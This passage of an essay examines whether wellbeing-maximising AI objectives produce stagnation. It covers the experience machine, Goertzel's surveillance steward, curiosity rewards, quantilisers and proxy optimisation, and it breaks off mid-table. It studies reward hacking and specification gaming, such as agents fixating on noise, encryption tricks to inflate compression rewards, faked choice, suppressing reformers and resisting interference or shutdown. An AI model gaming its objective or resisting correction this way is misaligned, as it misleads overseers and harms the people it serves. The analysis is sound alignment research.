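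In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking American students to imagine that they were already in the machine. He gave them different descriptions of the real life they could return to. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked about a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed Boris's story so that both lives would be equally happy.

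| Question | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Would you enter the machine? (Weijers) | 16% |
| You are already inside. Would you stay? (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Would you stay if your real life is in a maximum-security prison? (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Would you stay if you are really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco? (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Should Boris choose the machine if it is far more enjoyable? (Weijers) | 55% |
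| Should Boris choose the machine if both lives are equally happy? (Rowland) | 10% |

If people usually refuse to enter the experience machine because they are strongly attached to reality, most should have chosen to leave it for Monaco. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

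Status quo bias seems to explain only part of the reaction. In an earlier round of Weijers's experiment, describing Boris as someone who had already lived half his life in each place raised support for the machine from 48% to 60%. Most of the remaining difference from Nozick's question came from asking people to choose for a stranger and removing distractions, such as the fear that the machine would break down. Weijers concludes that his fairest version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter. The bias may sometimes be rational. *Experience machine experiments* describes Basil Smith's suggestion that people stay where they are to keep their existing relationships.

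Rowland argues that people can value reality and still think that a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. When both lives were equally pleasant, 73 of his 81 participants chose the real one for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A stronger objection is that choosing reality in this version means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. The result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, which could be very small.

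All of this bears on stagnation only indirectly, because the machine could provide a new adventure every day. The philosopher Kelly Inglis surveyed people about a closer case, a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure without a simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve. Status quo bias could have influenced them too. It would also influence people who already lived in a happy, unchanging world, so they would probably vote to keep it even if they could have a better one.

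### Happiness without science or risk

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows people in laboratories to fit their jobs, conditions them to enjoy those jobs, and gives them a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. Its motto is "Community, Identity, Stability". Mustapha Mond, a ruler who was once a physicist, suppresses new science because discoveries could upset this arrangement. He says the government also holds back labour-saving inventions because workers with more free time turned out to be less content. Mond treats these inventions much as the town's assistant treats the college.

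Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1949) is about robots built to serve people and guard them from harm. The robots stop people from doing anything dangerous, including much scientific research, and drug those who are still unhappy. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes the robots' tragic flaw as valuing human happiness infinitely and human will not at all.

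The novels are imperfect tests because they combine stagnation with coercion. Huxley's state deliberately stunts its lower castes before birth, and Williamson's robots do not let people refuse their help. A hedonist can also condemn Huxley's world for the poor quality of its pleasures. Pearce argues that people with secure and much deeper happiness would probably become more varied.

If everyone in Huxley's world instead had normal abilities and deep pleasures, and had freely agreed not to use the inventions, the remaining objection would be that they had given up finding things out. That would be a loss in itself only if knowledge has value beyond the pleasure it brings.

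### The mistakes an unchanging world would keep

A hedonist can dismiss the loss of knowledge but not the argument from moral progress. Goertzel points out that at many times in history most people thought slavery was ethical. An AI that had fixed society around their values would have kept slavery, and the people whose satisfaction it measured might have been very content. The present generation is unlikely to be the first with no serious moral mistakes, and a world fixed around today's values would keep the ones people haven't noticed yet.

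For example, suppose the town's mood score of 8.1 comes from 1,000 residents and leaves out 200 seasonal workers, who live in bad housing and would rate their evenings a 3. The true average is then 7.25. Better housing would raise the workers' rating to 7, but paying for it would lower the residents' rating to 7.9. A hedonist should support the plan, because the true average would rise to 7.75, but the assistant would oppose it, because the score would fall by 0.2. The town needs someone to ask why the workers aren't counted, and a system that protects the score has a reason to discourage that question.

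The argument supports keeping the ability to correct mistakes, which is different from constant change. Values can get worse as well as better, and a society that never settles anything could lose good ones. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts may object to the word "mistake", though it could just mean a view that people would give up if they knew more. A world whose technology and pleasures stayed the same for centuries would avoid much of this danger if its people went on arguing about how to treat one another.

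### Why moral reform is irritating

Moral reform often annoys people, which would lower a mood score. *Why Moral Progress is Annoying* (Westra and Kelly, 2024) gives examples from the history of sexual harassment at work. In 1975, the New York Times reported that when women complained, employers had told them they were prudish and couldn't take a joke. Five years later, a personnel executive predicted that new rules would leave men afraid to speak to a woman in the office without consulting a lawyer.

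People learn their society's unwritten rules so well that they usually follow them without thinking. When those rules change, ordinary behaviour takes effort and people make embarrassing mistakes, as tourists do in an unfamiliar country. Westra and Kelly call the resulting discomfort affective friction. They warn against the "eyeroll heuristic": "if it's preachy and annoying, it's okay to ignore it".

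Friction is weak evidence against a reform because good and bad reforms both cause it. Suppose a reform has an even chance of being good, and that 80% of good reforms and 90% of bad ones cause friction at first. Friction then lowers the chance that the reform is good from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 47%.

The psychology behind friction keeps people conforming to whatever norms surround them, so it protects unjust norms as readily as just ones. This is a reply to the objection that friction works like an immune system, keeping out harmful norms while rejecting a few good ones, though Westra and Kelly accept that it sometimes has this effect. Annoyance is still unpleasant, and a hedonist should count it as a harm of reform, but can do so without treating it as a sign that the reform is wrong.

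Other kinds of discomfort can be more informative. Westra and Kelly discuss the philosopher Celine Leboeuf's work on the alienation and anger of people who face racism in everyday life. Their anger is a response to a lasting feature of society, and it can drive reform. But it may be hard to tell apart from discomfort with an unfamiliar rule, so someone who is only unused to a new rule may feel oppressed by it. An assistant that calmed everybody down would reduce backlash, but it would also weaken the anger that leads people to demand something better.

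### What stability protects

Change can also destroy a good world. Goertzel feared that advanced genetic engineering and nanotechnology could eventually make it easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth. One response he considered was Cautious Developmentalism, which means keeping things as they are if they are basically good and exploring changes only very carefully.

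Goertzel describes an AI steward, which he also calls "AI Big Brother", whose goal would be to keep itself and humanity much as they are, with local improvements such as less disease and hunger. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would increase its own intelligence only in response to an outside threat, such as an alien invasion. Goertzel thinks such an AI would be much easier to build than one that stays safe while repeatedly improving itself.

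Life under the steward might be very good. Goertzel imagines small city-states of like-minded people, free from economic need, who make spectacular progress in mathematics, music and art. The steward and a few selected scientists would slowly study more dangerous technologies. Any move towards fundamentally transforming life and mind would need the agreement of the steward and the vast majority of people.

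Someone who values growth could have good reason to accept such a pause, because extinction would end growth as well as pleasure. As an invented example, if unrestricted technology carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the steward cut the annual risk to 0.1%, the chance would be about 90%.

The steward would have to analyse vast amounts of surveillance data to find people plotting against the established order. It might also scan brains for dangerous ideas, or alter the minds of researchers who refused to stop. Goertzel disliked the plan because it clashed with his values of growth, choice and happiness, but he thought it might be the best option if nobody could work out in time how self-improving AI would behave. He also thought some power bloc would probably build the steward to serve its own interests.

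The requirement for popular agreement is meant to keep the pause from becoming lock-in, but it works only if people can freely argue for ending the pause. Abolitionists also plotted against an established order, and a steward that suppressed dangerous ideas could suppress the ones that might have persuaded a majority.

There may be a case for stability even where change isn't dangerous. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* argues that it can be rational to favour valuable things that already exist. A town could reasonably keep its old main street even if a new one would be slightly better. When Philip Sutton raised a similar point after reading a draft of Goertzel's essay, Goertzel replied that preservation conflicts with growth only in a universe so full that every part of it already matters to someone. Most towns, for example, can keep an old street and still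 have room for a college.

### Where theories of wellbeing disagree

Whether stagnation is a loss in itself depends on what else, if anything, is good for people besides pleasure.

| What is good for people | Is a happy, unchanging world worse in itself? |
|---|---|
| The total amount of pleasure | No |
| Pleasure, with extra weight on variety | Yes, if the same experiences keep repeating |
| Getting what they actually want | Only if they want change or discovery |
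| Getting what they would want if well informed | Only if they would then want change or discovery |
| A list that includes achievement, discovery or personal growth | Yes, even if nobody minds |
| A list of goods that can stay as they are, such as friendship and health | No |

The second row is close to Bramble's own position. He defines hedonism as the view that two people with exactly the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off. This definition doesn't require adding pleasures up, so he can also emphasise how diverse they are. This kind of hedonist would object to a world that replayed one perfect evening for ever, but not to one with varied evenings and no new science.

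Desire theories give the least stable answers because of adaptive preferences: people's desires adjust to what is available to them. Once everyone has stopped wanting a college, for example, the only desire theories that can still count its absence as a loss are those based on what people would want if they were informed.

The views on which a happy but unchanging world would not be a bad outcome can still treat stagnation as a risk. People may have less pleasure than they could, the measure may leave someone out, or a society that has stopped learning may be unable to deal with a new disease. To see no loss in stagnation, someone who holds one of these views would also have to be certain that the world is as good as it can be, that it will last and that the measure includes everyone, and no designer could be certain of all that.

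## Adding growth, novelty and choice to the objective

A designer who thinks a happy but unchanging world would lack something could add what is missing to the objective. Goertzel tried this in the same 2004 essay that describes the cautious steward. The AI he preferred would improve itself repeatedly while pursuing happiness, growth and choice together.

### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel begins with Cosmic Hedonism, his name for the view that the total happiness in the universe matters most. He worries that the best outcome on this view might be a "universal orgasm", a single wave of joy in which mind, life and everything else people know have disappeared. He admits that everyone may want this in some sense.

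Goertzel therefore adds growth, which he defines as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Unchanging bliss creates no new patterns, so it scores nothing for growth. He would allow bliss if new patterns kept forming within it.

A system that valued only joy and growth could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones, because people are far from maximally happy and may not be very good at producing patterns. Goertzel therefore adds choice to the objective, so that beings may decide their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. This gives the system some reason to help a struggling person instead of replacing them.

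| What the system values | What it might still do |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Create constant bliss without thought or life |
| Happiness and growth | Replace people with happier, more productive minds |
| Happiness, growth and choice | Override a choice when enough happiness and growth are at stake |
| Choice first, with the others only settling conflicts | Let everyone refuse growth for ever |

Goertzel considered and rejected the last option. He imagined every mind choosing to live alone in a simulated world of video games. Their choices would never conflict, so happiness and growth would never count, and they could stay unhappy and stagnant forever. He wanted people to be able to refuse growth, but he didn't want their refusal always to take priority.

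A system usually can't maximise several quantities at once. Goertzel accepts that it would have to maximise a weighted average, and that different weights would lead to different outcomes. Suppose the town's assistant scores both mood and growth from 0 to 10, and gives growth a weight of w and mood a weight of 1 − w. Another few years of concerts would average 8.1 for mood and 1 for growth, while the college plan would average 7.6 and 4. The assistant supports the college when

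7.6(1 − w) + 4w > 8.1(1 − w) + w,

which means when w is above 1/7, or about 14%. With a weight of 10%, it would go on advising against the college. With a weight of 90%, it would accept a loss of almost nine points of mood for one more point of growth. Goertzel doesn't suggest any numbers. If happiness has no upper limit, no fixed weight even rules out the universal orgasm, because sufficiently intense bliss would make up for the lack of growth.

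### Values inside the machine

Goertzel planned to build these values into Novamente, an AI system he was designing with collaborators. Its developers would teach it partly as people teach children, by setting an example and scolding it when it behaved badly. They would also inspect and adjust its internal workings.

The rest of the plan concerned the structure of Novamente, which consists of many semi-autonomous processes that work on a shared store of knowledge. Goertzel wanted to reward the concept-creating process for any concept that contained a lot of new pattern, if thinking about it also tended to lead to positive feelings. He would similarly steer the system's reasoning towards surprising conclusions. Choice would come from letting each process make its own decisions within limits set by the whole system. He hoped that any other set of values would then seem unnatural to the system.

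However, much of this joy, growth and choice would belong to the machine. Novamente could keep forming delightful new concepts while the town's residents heard the same concerts every month. Letting a piece of software make its own decisions also gives the system no reason to respect a resident's decisions. Goertzel also proposed a design that would study and simulate the other minds in the universe. The system might then learn what residents wanted, but that wouldn't by itself make it care. The essay reports no experiments with these designs, and Goertzel thought this kind of AI riskier than the steward.

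### Novelty that teaches something

Counting patterns also does not show which ones are worth having. A long list of random digits is complex in the sense that no shorter description would reproduce it, but few people would call it growth. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Complex Novelty* proposes a narrower test, in which an activity counts as new if it teaches something.

The essay begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software. Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. A program gives him a new passion at random intervals, and earlier passions led him to write more than 300 comic operas and study the brain for 67 years. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. The latest table leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the previous 162,328, and Yudkowsky writes that a mind that changes so little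 is scarcely experiencing time.

Learning is fun, in Yudkowsky's account, but it also uses up the available fun, because novelty runs out. For example, someone solving their first Rubik's Cube may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave most of the others alone, or that some arrangements are impossible to reach. They learn less from the second cube, and little that is new even from a larger one.

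This seems to imply that clever people run out of fun sooner, and that Peer should make himself stupid enough to find each table leg challenging. Yudkowsky replies that as people learn, some problems become too easy to be interesting, but others go from impossible to very hard. A chimpanzee, for example, can't enjoy the ideas behind a Rubik's Cube because it can't understand them.

He isn't certain that the supply is endless. He offers a suggestive example, the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a simple idealised computer with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. For one to five states, the answers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. No single program can calculate the answer for every number of states, which suggests that larger machines will always behave in ways nobody has seen before. But he accepts that a reader may not want to study slightly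 larger machines forever.

One commenter made a similar point, that any problem invented just to be difficult seemed no better than another table leg. This is a serious objection to a measure that counts lessons regardless of whether they matter to anyone. Another pointed out that four legs make a table, and that people enjoy making things without needing to learn from each one. That is a good reason not to apply the test to every activity. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* proposes a weaker requirement, a small but steady supply of new things at a middle level, between breathing and one's deepest values. By that standard, the town can repeat a favourite concert, but something has gone wrong if residents learn nothing new for ten years.

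### Rewarding learning instead of surprise

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already turned a similar idea into a reward for machines. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes rewarding an agent whenever it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed. If a record takes 1,000 bits and the agent discovers a regularity that shortens it to 600, the reward is 400. If the agent then finds no further regularity, the next reward is zero.

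Let K_t be the length of the agent's best description of a fixed record after t steps. The reward at step t is K_(t−1) − K_t, so the total after T steps is K_0 − K_T. This total can't exceed K_0 however long the agent studies the record, so if the reward represents fun, learning uses up the fun the record can provide.

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions earns no further reward in a dark room, where it soon predicts everything it sees, or in front of a screen of random noise, which it never learns to predict. This avoids the main weakness of an older kind of curiosity, which rewards prediction errors themselves. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that when events are random, even a perfect model keeps making errors, so an agent that seeks errors will go wherever events are most random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In the study's experiments,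 agents learned much more slowly in a maze with a noisy TV, although some eventually found the maze's reward reliably.

One attempted solution was to ignore anything the agent couldn't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts how other researchers defeated this by giving the agent a remote control. The agent could then affect the TV noise, so the method no longer ignored it.

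*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several rewards on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 450 cells on the left had a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, while each cell on the right showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agents had 35,000 steps to train a model to predict what each cell would show. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable left half across five runs.

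| What the agent received a reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Surprise, measured by its current prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Reducing its error in one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing, because it moved at random | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimate of what it could never learn to predict | 1.86 |

A model that has learned nothing and guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 0.5 × √200, or about 7.07. The surprise-seeking agent had therefore learned essentially nothing about the left half, because it had spent nearly all its time looking at noise.

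The simplest form of learning progress did worse than moving at random. It measured how much the error fell after one training step on one observation, which is unreliable. The most successful agent had a second network that estimated how much error would remain after all possible learning. On a random cell, the error and the estimate were both 7.1, so subtracting one from the other left no reward for staying. This agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps on the learnable side, compared with 42.6% for random movement. The grid was tiny and had no obstacles, which made random movement unusually effective.

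*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a test in which an agent drove a simulated car and could choose to freeze the car and replace its readings with random numbers, a little like using the delusion box. Adding this option cut a learning-progress agent's coverage of the car's possible states from 76.5% to 67.0%. It cut coverage from 90.9% to 12.8% for one method based on prediction errors. Noise therefore reduced exploration much less when the agent was rewarded for learning progress, but the other method explored more when there was no noise.

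These agents had to learn about the world themselves. An assistant with the same reward might keep experimenting on the town, then lose its reason to pay attention to residents once it could predict them. To prevent residents from stagnating, a designer would have to reward the assistant for what residents learn, which it can only estimate from sources such as exams and course records.

### When a bonus becomes a new target

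A bonus for curiosity can also distract an agent from its original task. In a small simulated world built for *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a large enough bonus led an agent to watch a noisy TV instead of collecting the reward its designers cared about. The study fixed this by reshaping the bonus so that the agent explored more efficiently without changing which policy was best.

This is a good solution when designers trust the original reward, but it would do little for the town. If the original reward is the mood score and holding concerts is the best way to raise it, holding concerts remains the best policy after reshaping. The bonus would help only if the assistant had overlooked a policy that raises the mood score even more. A bonus can make the assistant support the college despite a lower mood score only by changing which policy is best, and then the assistant can gain reward by pursuing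 the bonus in ways nobody intended.

Learning progress can be gamed in this way. According to the online article *unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber proposed in a 2009 talk that the best and most moral objective for an AI was to maximise gains in compression, and he expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypted very regular streams of ones and zeros and then revealed the keys.

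Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The result looks like a million bits of noise. Once the AI has the key, it can reproduce the stream from just that key and a short set of instructions, so it earns a reward of nearly a million. It can then repeat the process with a new key. The limit on the total reward from one record doesn't prevent this, because the AI can produce any number of records.

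The test in *Complex Novelty* would handle the devices better, because the second teaches the same general lesson as the first. Yudkowsky imagines collecting everything people have ever learned and "keeping only one of every lesson that had the same moral". But he doesn't give a formula for deciding when two lessons have the same moral. An AI rewarded according to a poor formula could disguise an old lesson as a new one.

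Goertzel's growth is easier to exploit, since the assistant could write a million pages of intricate local history that nobody would read. A commenter in the online discussion *complexity based moral values* argues that people value complex things, but that the complexity is a result of what they value and isn't worth pursuing in itself. The commenter compares this to truth and consistency, since true beliefs are consistent with each other but making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true.

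### Scoring several parts of a good life

Some designers would measure wellbeing in more detail instead of adding a general term for growth. In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise systems that recognise emotions without considering what the emotions are for. They treat feelings as serving people's goals, so a researcher's disappointment after a setback can be useful if it leads to a better approach. Their ideal AI would attend to a person's immediate concerns and long-term wellbeing, as well as the wellbeing of the group.

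To measure these things, researchers would ask people to report several times a day on what they believed, wanted and did, what happened and how they felt. They would use the reports to build a causal simulation of each person, then train the AI by letting it interact with the simulations. In principle, such an AI could accept two unpleasant years of building works because residents would gain skills afterwards. But it would learn from simulated reactions, so it could exploit a mistake in the simulation much as Hibbard's machine might exploit a mistake about smiles. Yin and colleagues also define alignment with wellbeing as changing the world to fit people's preferences better, which doesn't help residents whose wants have already shrunk. They have not tested their conceptual framework as a working system.

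In August 2026, Ruan and colleagues proposed measuring six kinds of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would combine survey answers with other data, such as sick leave, debt, volunteering and air quality. A weighted sum of the six gives a flourishing score, F. They define Return on Flourishing as the change in F divided by the resources used to achieve it.

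A weighted sum can hide a serious loss, so Ruan and colleagues set further conditions for expanding the use of an AI system:

- The overall return must be positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No kind of wellbeing may fall below an agreed minimum.
- No group that the system substantially affects may suffer an unacceptable loss.
- The result must hold up under different weights and measures.
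- The system must do at least as well as any feasible alternative.

In their hypothetical example, AI changes about 2,000 jobs at a company. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers have less autonomy and find less meaning in their work. An ordinary business review might approve the change, but these rules would require the company to redesign it.

Ruan and colleagues also cite a benchmark that scored 28 language models on seven aspects of flourishing and combined each model's scores with a geometric mean. Scores of 9 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of only √(9 × 1) = 3, so one good result can't easily make up for a bad one. The benchmark grades what models write and doesn't measure what happens to their users. The broader framework hasn't had a field trial, and Ruan and colleagues say it isn't ready to be an AI's reward function by itself.

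Using several measures makes gaming harder only if a trick that raises one doesn't also raise the others. Cheerful messages, for example, might improve residents' answers about mood, belonging and purpose at once. Administrative data would help, but it can mislead too. Ruan and colleagues note that greater use of support services could mean either that people are doing worse or that they can get help more easily.

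Their scheme has an advantage over the mood score, because a programme that leaves flourishing unchanged compared with the alternative earns no return. But dividing by cost favours small, cheap improvements. A messaging campaign that raises F by 0.1 at a cost of 1 has a return of 0.1, while a college that raises F by 5 at a cost of 100 has a return of only 0.05, despite doing 50 times as much good. Learning also isn't one of the six kinds of wellbeing, although the hypothetical company would ask workers about opportunities to learn.

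### Forced growth and nominal choice

Including learning in the score could cause a different problem by giving the assistant a reason to pressure residents into studying. An assistant rewarded for each course residents complete might make evening classes a condition of getting concert tickets. It would also have reason to prefer ten easy certificates to one difficult qualification. A better test of learning would reduce the preference for easy courses but might increase the pressure on residents, because the assistant would then push them through harder courses.

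Goertzel's choice term is meant to protect people from forced growth, but in a weighted average, large enough gains in the other terms can outweigh a loss of choice. A firm right to refuse would protect people, but it would also allow his video-game worlds. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether stagnation is bad for someone who understands the alternatives and still chooses it. A right to refuse seems easier to defend if people can change their minds later, but a system could make that difficult without forbidding it.

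Choice is also easy to fake. Suppose the assistant measures choice as log₂ n, where n is the number of options it offers. A vote between the college and more concerts scores 1, while a vote among twelve nearly identical concerts scores about 3.6. Counting how often residents agree with its plans would be no better, since the assistant could raise that figure by persuading them to want less.

Goertzel saw part of this problem in discussing another writer's suggestion that ethics should consist of finding rules people will accept. He observed that ignorance or self-delusion often leads people to accept rules that are bad for them by their own standards. His remedy was a community that becomes steadily more knowledgeable, intelligent and self-aware. In such a community, the orphan in the monastery might learn what a gardener's life is like before deciding to stay. But a designer would still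 have to measure knowledge and self-awareness, and an assistant that chose what residents learned could influence what they decided.

The same difficulty arises for most things a designer might add. Arbital's *Complexity of value* discusses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value, and argues that many of them probably have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from the worthless ones. A resident's hard-won new skill and a meaningless certificate may both count as growth until someone works out how to tell them apart.

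Goertzel later moved away from fixed objectives altogether. *Open-Ended Motivations* calls a system "closed-ended" if it reduces everything to one expected reward. Goertzel would instead let an AI examine and revise its own rewards while it tried both to preserve itself as an individual and to grow into something beyond its present form. Such an AI would have no permanent score to exploit. But Goertzel accepts that predicting its goals after it transforms itself will generally be impossible or impractical. It might avoid stagnation by losing interest in the town, and its aim of preserving itself could give it a reason to resist being switched off.

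## Limiting optimisation and keeping the measure open to revision

A designer can keep adding terms to an objective and still leave something out. It may be safer to accept that the objective will always be incomplete, and either have the system optimise it less strongly or make it easy for people to replace.

### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing system has a target, T, and accepts any option whose expected score is at least T.

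Suppose the town's assistant has a target of 7.5 and can choose among three plans for next year. The concerts would score 8.1, digging up the street for the college would score 7.6, and putting a mild euphoric drug in the water would score 9.9. A maximiser would choose the drug, while a satisficer could choose any of the three, so the target removes the pressure to drug people but doesn't rule it out. The satisficer's choice would probably depend on the order in which it considers the plans. If it starts with what it is already doing, it will choose the concerts without considering the other plans.

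Weaker optimisation can produce stagnation sooner than maximising does. The maximiser that planned one resident's evenings tried new activities for about three years before settling on one that scored 9. A satisficer with a target of 8.5 would try nothing new, because the activity it already knows meets the target and a higher score would count as no better.

The designer could raise the target each time the assistant meets it. This would restart the search, but it would also gradually turn the satisficer back into a maximiser. Once the target passes 8.1, the drug is the only one of the three plans that qualifies.

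Even with a modest target, the assistant may go to great lengths to meet it. If the designer asks it to make sure the score stays above 7.5, it may try to make that outcome as certain as possible. Suppose the concerts have a 99% chance of keeping the score above 7.5, and the building works have a 60% chance. The assistant would oppose the works, and it could raise the 99% further by making it harder for the council to interfere.

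### Choosing from the better part of ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with a system that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, starts from a record of how often people take each possible action. It ranks the actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction, q, with common actions more likely to be picked than rare ones. It imitates people when q is 1 and behaves more like a maximiser as q shrinks.

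*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that can produce three outputs. The paper uses this example to explain how training on a flawed reward can favour a rare trick, but the example also suits this rule well.

| Output | How common it is | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

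A maximiser would always produce C, which has the highest proxy score and the lowest true value. A quantiliser with q at one half would take all of C's 2% and fill the remaining 48% with A. It would then produce A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time.

| Fraction (q) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
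| 0.05 | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 or less | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The best fraction here is about one half, but the proxy can't reveal this, because the proxy score goes on rising as q shrinks.

A quantiliser never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as people do. If people's usual behaviour causes an average harm of k that the score ignores, the quantiliser's average harm is at most k/q, or ten times the usual harm when q is 0.1. The same cap would have limited the wedding stories. If one story in a thousand originally ended with a wedding, a quantiliser with q at 0.1 could raise that to at most one in a hundred. The drift penalty sets no such fixed limit.

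The cap also limits what a quantiliser can achieve. If only one plan in a million would solve a hard problem, a quantiliser with q at 0.1 would find it at most once in 100,000 attempts on average.

Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee depends on the score leaving out harms and not benefits. Ordinary behaviour might look harmless on average only because some low-scoring actions do unmeasured good that offsets the harm from other actions. A quantiliser stops taking those low-scoring actions. If there is no limit to the unmeasured good an action could do, the guarantee no longer holds.

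This is a serious weakness for preventing stagnation, because the mood score leaves out the good a college does. Like a maximiser, a quantiliser would rank the college below the concerts, and it could never choose a plan that no town had tried. It would at least provide some variety. If the top tenth of plans contained ten kinds of concert, residents would hear all ten.

Carey tested quantilisers on three small tasks, using recordings of people doing each one. In every task the system received a proxy score, and Carey judged it by a different, true score.

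- A car between two hills received a score for being far to the right, when the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. A system trained to maximise the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A simulated hopping robot received a score for leaning forward, when the aim was to stay up and travel. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
- A pinball player received the game's own score, but Carey deducted points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser trapped it where it would bounce for ever.

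The quantilisers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 did much better with the robot, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse with the car and the pinball table. Pinball was the task where the guarantee applied, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would work best.

A cap is harder to apply when a system makes many decisions in a row. If the system applies a cap of ten separately to each of ten decisions, a particular sequence could become up to ten billion times as common as it was. Applying the cap to whole plans is safer, but there are usually far too many plans to list. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for decision problems with a finite number of states, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A realistic model of a town would still have an enormous number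 of states.

### Aiming for a value instead of a maximum

An aspiration-based agent aims for a total score that equals, on average, a value set by its designer, called an aspiration, rather than maximising the score. At each step, the agent works out the lowest and highest totals it could expect after each action. It picks one action that would fall short of the aspiration and one that would overshoot, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration. It then sets a new aspiration for the situation it has reached and repeats the process.

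If the town's assistant has an aspiration of 7.9 for the year, it could choose at random between the building works, at 7.6, and the concerts, at 8.1. The concerts would have a probability of (7.9 − 7.6)/(8.1 − 7.6), or 60%, and the works 40%. This assistant isn't biased against the college, though residents may not like a lottery deciding the matter. It also wouldn't choose a plan worth 9 unless it balanced that plan with a worse one, so the aspiration limits improvement. Giving the assistant a range instead of a single value would relax this limit without removing it.

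An agent can meet its target on average and still produce extreme results. A system asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could do so on average by choosing at random between an ice age and runaway heating. Researchers who work on these agents know this, and respond that a great many plans usually meet the same aspiration. The agent can therefore choose among them by other criteria, such as how predictable the result is or how much the plan alters its surroundings. These criteria should make an agent safer, but they would also favour plans that change little, like another year of concerts rather than two years of digging.

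Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a stricter version of the same caution, in which the system may not change anything its proxy leaves out. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else gets worse. But the system also can't improve anything the proxy omits, so a town whose score leaves out skills would keep exactly the skills it has.

### Changing the proxy before it does harm

Keeping the same proxy for too long is a problem even if the proxy works well at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that people can end up arbitrarily badly off applies only if some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, and only if there is no limit to how bad things can get. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that both requirements are irrelevant, and offers a simpler condition.

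In his example, a world contains x units of happiness and y units of beauty. Neither can fall below zero, limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, and the world's value is x + y. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if it began with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each.

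Neth therefore compares the outcome with the present. His condition, Actual Balance, holds if the world now has more than the minimum of something the proxy leaves out, and every possible world with only the minimum of it would be worse than this one. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are today. In the town, it would hold if no improvement in mood could make up for losing all the skilled workers. That seems plausible, but the result concerns the long run and does not show when the decline will start.

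An obvious remedy is to change the proxy before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this using an attribute's sensitivity, which they define as how much people gain from each unit of shared resources spent on it. In their content feed example, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s, so the scarcest attribute has the highest sensitivity. At each update, the designers give the system a proxy containing only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system keeps all other attributes constant.

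Suppose the feed starts with 8 of advertising revenue, 4 each of engagement quality and content diversity, and 2 of community wellbeing. As before, the squares can't add up to more than 100.

| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total |
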